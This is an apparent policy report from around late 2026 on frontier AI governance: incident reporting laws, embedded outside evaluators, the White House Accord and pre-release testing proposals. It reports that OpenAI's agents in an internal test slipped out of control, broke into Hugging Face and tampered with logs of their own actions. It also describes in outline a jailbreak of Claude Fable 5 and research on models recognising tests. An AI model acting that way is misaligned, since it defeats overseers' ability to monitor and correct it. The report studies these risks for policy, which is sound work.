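Governments can also collect evidence themselves. Wiblin wants congressional committees to question company staff under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power the companies are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Fist and colleagues would place CAISI staff inside the companies as evaluators.

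But Fist and colleagues would not require companies to publish how much of their AI research they have automated. They think companies should share these figures voluntarily and that legally required public disclosure should focus on risk management, such as safety plans and incident reports. This fits badly with their own findings that most of the important information stays inside the companies and that the commercial and geopolitical objections to sharing it are manageable. By Casper and colleagues' reasoning, uncertainty about automation is a reason to make reporting the figures compulsory. Companies could report them to CAISI in confidence, which would meet most of the commercial objections and be a small burden if the acceleration never came.

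## Making companies report, and placing evaluators inside them

California and the European Union already require AI companies to report some accidents to a public authority, and New York will from January 2027. Other measures would have companies disclose how far they have automated their research, hire outside auditors, or let evaluators work in their offices. All these measures differ mainly in how much they leave to the company's judgment. That matters because OpenAI's staff saw early signs of the Hugging Face break-in but did not realize what the signs meant.

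### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they have 24 hours to tell law enforcement, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis of the bill. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident:

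- someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category requires no actual harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

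New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In the version that legislators passed in June 2025, incidents also included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definition of an incident much closer to California's.

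The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets deadlines for these reports, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health or property. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

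The last column below shows when a report on the Hugging Face break-in would have been due if the incident qualified. Each deadline runs from 20 July 2026, when OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July, had the act been in force |
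| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |

A report to the EU was probably due, though one of the two models involved was unreleased and the EU's rules apply most clearly to models already on the market. The Commission's power to fine developers began eight days after the report would have been due.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But more than two weeks after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research published findings that described agents tampering with the logs of their own actions, which looks much more like the deception category. OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests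 designed to provoke deception may not apply. It is still debatable whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the legal researchers at LawAI think it "far from clear" that any of the state laws would have required a report.

The definition of an incident mattered more than the reporting deadlines. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, before any of the dates in the table. A report would have been much more useful in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If that had counted as an incident, California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack.

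Starting the reporting deadline at discovery also gives more time to a company that monitors its agents badly. KQED points out that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. New York's rule is a little stricter because its 72-hour deadline starts once the developer has enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

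California's legislators seem to have been thinking mostly of released products. According to the law's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), incident reporting helps to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. In August OpenAI, which had once fought the law, asked the state to close this gap, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under the proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Read strictly, that might not cover agents that had so far broken into only OpenAI's own systems, as was the case with these agents by 26 June.

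### What happens to a report

The Office of Emergency Services collects reports but can't order a developer to act on them. Starting in January 2027, it will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary once a year, so legislators might not read about a February 2027 incident until January 2028. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation such as failing to report.

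On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, relying on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint also cites more than 80 occasions in tests when agents slipped out of OpenAI's control, a count the company had given the state. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

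The suit may make other companies less candid, since the complaint cites a count of failures that OpenAI itself handed over. American aviation deals with this problem by protecting pilots who report. Since 1976 they have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. A similar scheme for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses, while leaving them liable for harm to others.

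### Indicators of automated research

Incident reports cover what has gone wrong. GovAI also wants companies to report four things that would show whether an intelligence explosion was starting: how much of their AI research they have automated, how fast their AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. A company could distort any of these without lying outright.

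The share of research that a company reports as automated depends on whether it counts tasks or hours. Suppose a research team has 80 tasks that take an hour each and 20 that take 20 hours each, and AI does all the short ones. The team has automated 80% of its tasks but only 17% of its hours. A company could also lower its figure by having an employee approve each step without really supervising the work.

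A company can make its pace of progress look slower by delaying tests of its strongest internal model until after the reporting date, or faster by training on material that resembles the test. Even honest analysts can disagree widely, as the range of estimates for Anthropic's speed-up showed. A government tester with its own unpublished questions would make results harder to game, though the tester would still need to know that a model existed.

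**Allocation of spending.** Much of the work that makes a model obey instructions also makes it more useful, so an accountant could classify it as either safety or capability research. A company that spends $500 million of its $10 billion research budget on safety could raise the safety share from 5% to 15% by relabelling another $1 billion of training, without changing the research it does.

**AI in high-stakes decisions.** A company can truthfully report that a person approved every major training run, even if that person spent two minutes reading each AI recommendation and accepted them all. Regulators would learn more from how often people overruled the AI and how long they took to decide, but staff who knew about these measures could reject a few unimportant recommendations to improve the numbers.

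Companies may overstate or understate a figure depending on how it will be used. Anthropic published its figure for automated research voluntarily, a few months before a planned stock market flotation, when evidence of rapid progress might please investors. If the same figure could trigger a restriction, the company would have a reason to keep it low. Securities law penalises companies for misleading investors, so regulators could compare what a company tells them with what it tells its investors.

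The closest existing duty is also in SB 53, which requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Each developer decides how to assess that risk, so two companies' summaries may not be comparable. These indicators are therefore useful mainly for raising questions, and someone has to be able to ask them.

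### Outside audits

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Anthropic has proposed something similar for the whole country. In June, Amodei called for developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. InfoCom reports that his November outline would extend risk assessment to models still in training or used only internally.

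The original version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would require auditors to enrol in a public state register before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report them for misconduct.

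The legal protection in SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under Amodei's November outline, by contrast, a company would remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had complied with every safety rule. AB 1405's register would help people check who an auditor is, but not whether the auditor can find a fault in a frontier model.

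An audit also needs a standard, and SB 53 doesn't set one. According to the Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find no fault with a company that faithfully followed a weak plan. Zvi worries that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little, and notes that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from the safety policy it wrote for itself. He still supports independent audits, but wants to know what would make them effective.

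### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, also relies on auditors. It is a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms, under which each company agrees to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems
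- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

These terms resemble ordinary corporate auditing, and a company that followed them carefully would probably have caught the Hugging Face agents sooner. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government or the public anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet and work out standards among themselves.

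The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), treats it as a turn towards corporate self-policing, only months after a June order set up voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. The accord does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company went back on its voluntary commitments.

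A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because regulators can sue companies that mislead the public about their practices. California's suit against OpenAI includes such a claim. If a company announced independent audits and then skipped them, that would be useful evidence for a prosecutor, but someone would first have to discover that the audits hadn't happened.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

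An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. In September, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

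On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

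| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
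| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet settled |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

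OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi calls them worthwhile projects with credible partners, but says the evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

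In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI replies that this is a first phase and that evaluators will see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. It also says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible, because the accord commits it to much less than Altman asked for.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

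Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside large banks. Those supervisors work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR's staff are in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited them. If they find something alarming, they can write about it, within limits, but they can't make anyone act.

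Even supervisors with legal powers can fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. This is a good reason to decide in advance what should happen when an evaluator finds a problem.

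Banking also offers a way to handle secrets. A bank supervisor's confidential findings go to an agency that can read them in full, even if the public never sees them. Under the voluntary agreements, nobody has arranged for a government agency to receive what a company redacts.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic pick their own evaluators, and an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of an evaluation team and can choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*,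 a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals may be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Critics also say that METR's donors and Anthropic's leaders have personal ties. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators neither own shares in the developer nor receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Those criteria are hard to reconcile with a claim in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, that Anthropic is paying Accenture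 $1 billion over five years. Accenture owns Faculty, which Anthropic has named as another evaluator. If the figure is right, most of the money may be for other services, but Accenture would still have a reason to please a very large customer.

METR's record is the best reply to the charge of dependence. While Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, METR publicly reported that his company had roughly doubled its pace. One unflattering report doesn't remove the incentive, though, and a less established evaluator might have been more cautious.

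An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how to weaken that incentive. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most, and measuring smoke is far easier than judging an AI model. But a government could copy the arrangement cheaply. If a team of six cost $3 million a year, teams at five companies would cost $15 million, which a levy on the companies could easily cover.

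### Secrets, and too few people

According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This fear is reasonable, since an evaluator may need to know how a company trains its models to judge the risk, and that is also what a competitor would most like to know. Some evaluators, such as METR, now work inside two rival companies. Accounting firms manage the risk of leaks between competing clients by keeping their teams apart, which is harder for a small nonprofit.

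Anthropic's agreement with METR handles publication better than most. It defines in advance the categories that Anthropic may redact, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it was justified. Readers still have to trust METR's description. Redactions were much heavier in the separate study of Anthropic's research speed, which ETV Bharat says began well before the embedding. Giving CAISI the unredacted version in confidence would let at least one other body check METR's estimate.

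Finding enough evaluators will be harder. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. METR's six evaluators would have to read a constant stream of risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Krell still prefers six to none, and sees the arrangement as a pilot that Anthropic should expand as its models improve.

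Evaluators already use AI to make up for the shortage of people. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days in total at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If evaluators have to rely on such tools, they will need to check a sample of the results by hand, which will leave them less time to investigate anything new.

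## Testing models before use, and the power to block them

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't stop a company from releasing a model, but the US government can. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, though nobody had agreed beforehand on what would make a model too dangerous to release. Several proposals for mandatory testing try to settle that question, but most would give the government less power to block a model than their supporters imply.

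### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend their own systems.

On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the controls also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States much like sending it abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on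 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. If these results are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers.

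Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unnecessary, but the government's explanation was much vaguer. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which no developer could test for in advance.

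The episode exposed a gap in the standards. The industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is (a jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic is now drafting a scale that scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
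- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first item, since weaker models could do the same work. Companies that write their own scale may make it too lenient, but the scale would still have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June.

### What governments can already do

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed up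 to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump's order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order still creates a good deal of machinery that a later Congress could make compulsory. The disclaimer applies only to that section of the order and doesn't limit other legal powers, including the export controls that the government used against Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the use of those controls as an escalation.

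Export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law because they restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, it could have kept Fable 5 available to all Americans, including criminals.

CAISI can test models for dangerous abilities but can't compel a company to take part or to withhold a model. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so an administration could shrink it without changing any law. The House draft that FedScoop describes would establish it in law and authorise $100 million a year through fiscal 2029.

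The European Commission has had much clearer powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they can challenge the fines in the EU's courts. But the AI Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model is released. The developer evaluates the model itself and may then release it, so the Commission will often be acting after people have started using it.

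### What an approval regime has to settle

The five American proposals differ on almost every step between building a model and releasing it. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on 10 June, alongside Amodei's essay calling for binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers the American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026. Amodei's November outline is the broadest, judging by the summaries in Diario TI and in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

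| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI | Nothing, since CAISI only recommends changes |
| Anthropic's framework | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
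| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | The developer's refusal to take part |
| American AI Security Act | Models that the Commerce Department defines | The NSA | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| Amodei's November outline | Models from frontier companies | Government agencies or licensed third parties | A risk that regulators judge unacceptable |

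A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is easy to check but goes out of date. If training keeps getting more efficient as fast as it has since GPT-2, abilities that now take 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years. A dangerous model could then fall below the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Anthropic suggests annual reviews and, eventually, a threshold based on what models can do.

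Who should test a model depends partly on the danger. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a good argument when the danger is hacking or weapons, where the best tests may be secret. It is less convincing for loss of control, because most of the expertise is in companies and small nonprofits. The NSA also uses software vulnerabilities for espionage, so it has its own interest in models that find them.

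Anthropic names four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is far broader. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover an ordinary bug. Its list of incidents includes erosion of healthy labor markets, so a tester using that list could find something wrong with every model.

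Under the same bill, though, a developer could still sell a model that failed every test. It would only have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the Energy Department asked for, possibly including the model's weights and training data. The minimum fine for refusing, $1 million a day, might not worry the largest companies. It comes to $365 million a year, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market flotation in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless describes the bill as a de facto regulatory scheme that would become a formal one. That seems plausible, since the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

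Anthropic's framework is milder than the blocking power Amodei called for in his June essay. The agency could act if a company hadn't published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

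But the framework doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a new model. Evaluators would review risk reports that companies publish every six months, so the public could be using a model for months before an outsider had assessed it. The framework also doesn't define "significant" numerically, so two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model had met the threshold.

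In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that was narrower still. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It is difficult to show that a risk is imminent by testing a model before release, because an evaluator might show that the model could help someone build a weapon but would rarely know that anyone was about to try.

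### Appeals, and the risk of abuse

Under the October draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Anthropic's framework offers more options. The agency might have to sue before imposing any remedy, or it might act first and let the company appeal through a fast-track court review. For imminent dangers, a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

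The temporary order looks like the best of these options. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its position if a court took six months to reverse a mistaken block. A justified block that had to wait six months for a judge would come too late to protect anyone.

According to Crowell & Moring, a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers Anthropic's draft weaker. In remarks quoted by Zvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says this may be because emergency powers would be the easiest part of the law for a president who disliked a particular AI company to abuse.

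Anthropic has grounds for concern, since the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon work in February, four months before the export controls. There is no good evidence that this dispute caused the suspension of Fable 5, but without a written standard, that is hard to rule out. One safeguard in Anthropic's framework would require officials to treat models of equivalent capability alike. Under that rule, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, officials would have had to explain why they suspended Fable 5 over an exploit that GPT-5.5 could also write.

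Zvi reads the October draft less charitably, and thinks Anthropic was more afraid of rules the government might enforce against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. He reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company would like in law. The November outline is tougher, but it is an essay, and companies reveal more about their priorities in the text they give to legislators.

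### Why companies' own thresholds are doubted

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in hacking, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

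The decision may have been sensible. The threshold led OpenAI to change its conduct before anyone outside could have forced it to, and a dangerous ability matters less if customers can't use it. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. If it had been wrong about the safeguards, nobody else was responsible for blocking the release.

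OpenAI has also reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which was responsible for this kind of assessment. The work may continue elsewhere in the company, and a reorganisation doesn't prove that standards have slipped. But it does show that a company can move or dismiss its own assessors without outside approval. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is when the public would most need the requirements to hold, and a legal threshold would at least apply to every company.

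### How far the aviation analogy holds

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants a regulator like the FAA. Engineers check that an aircraft meets the standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by calculating the risk from parts whose failure rates they have measured, not by flying it for a billion hours. If an aircraft has two independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

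Fable 5 also has layers of protection: training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen what gets through, and later analysis of how people have used it. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in 100. If the misses were independent, one attack in a million would succeed. But hackers look for wording that defeats all the layers together, and if whatever gets past one layer also gets past the others, one attack in 100 would succeed. Nobody has measured where the actual rate falls within this 10,000-fold range.

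Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says the answers that get past its new classifier may be too vague to help an attacker. It also thinks that making any model fully immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If so, a law that required immunity would block every model.

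An aircraft also stays much the same after certification, unless the manufacturer or an airline modifies it. But a model can become more dangerous without being changed, because users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. OpenAI's blueprint includes thresholds for retesting later versions, but a threshold tied to versions would not trigger a retest when people use a new technique on an old model.

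Amodei's analogy fits early aviation better than aviation today. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before the one-in-a-billion standard existed, and early inspectors could check little more than whether a design was strong enough to fly. Those crude tests were still better than none, and by that reasoning a government could start testing AI models now, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a model is safe.

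Regulators may also fail to act on a risk they have measured. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix its software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had also delegated much of the original safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. An AI regime in which the developer tests first and outsiders review its report could have the same weakness.

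### Tests that miss dangers, and models that recognise tests

Testing can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because other testers, or the same ones with more time, might find it. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, yet the government learned of the Amazon technique within three days of release. If Anthropic is right, the technique was minor, but a more serious one could have escaped the same checks.

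Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. They gave models transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass that test, though a model can also recognise a test without cheating on it.

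From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately designed to detect an emissions test and cut pollution until it was over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring cars in normal driving. The equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with samples of its real use, which requires access to logs and continues long after the release decision. A regulator that grants a licence once and never revisits it would miss this kind of failure.

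### Harm before release

A rule about releases can't prevent harm from internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban wouldn't cover internal use, although the duty to cooperate with testing could begin as early as training. OpenAI's blueprint has the same gap in its release tests, but it adds periodic outside assessments that would cover powerful models in internal use.

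Blocking a release can widen the gap between the models companies have and the models the public knows about. If the NSA took the full 60 days that the American AI Security Act allows, a developer could spend those two months using the model to build its successor. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, it would grow by about 40% in that time.

Amodei's November outline goes furthest on this point. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training it or using it internally, and that regulators could block either step. These are the right times to assess a model, but they are also when there is the least evidence. Before training starts, there is no model to test. Assessors can inspect the security of the computers, check that monitoring works, and extrapolate from smaller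 models, but they can't know which particular abilities will appear. A regulator would therefore have better grounds for blocking a training run over easily stolen weights than over what the model might learn to do.

### Deadlines and the shortage of testers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime needs doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. OpenAI accepts that CAISI would need to grow before testing became mandatory. It also wants a legal deadline, after which a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI hadn't finished testing it. The American AI Security Act has a similar provision.

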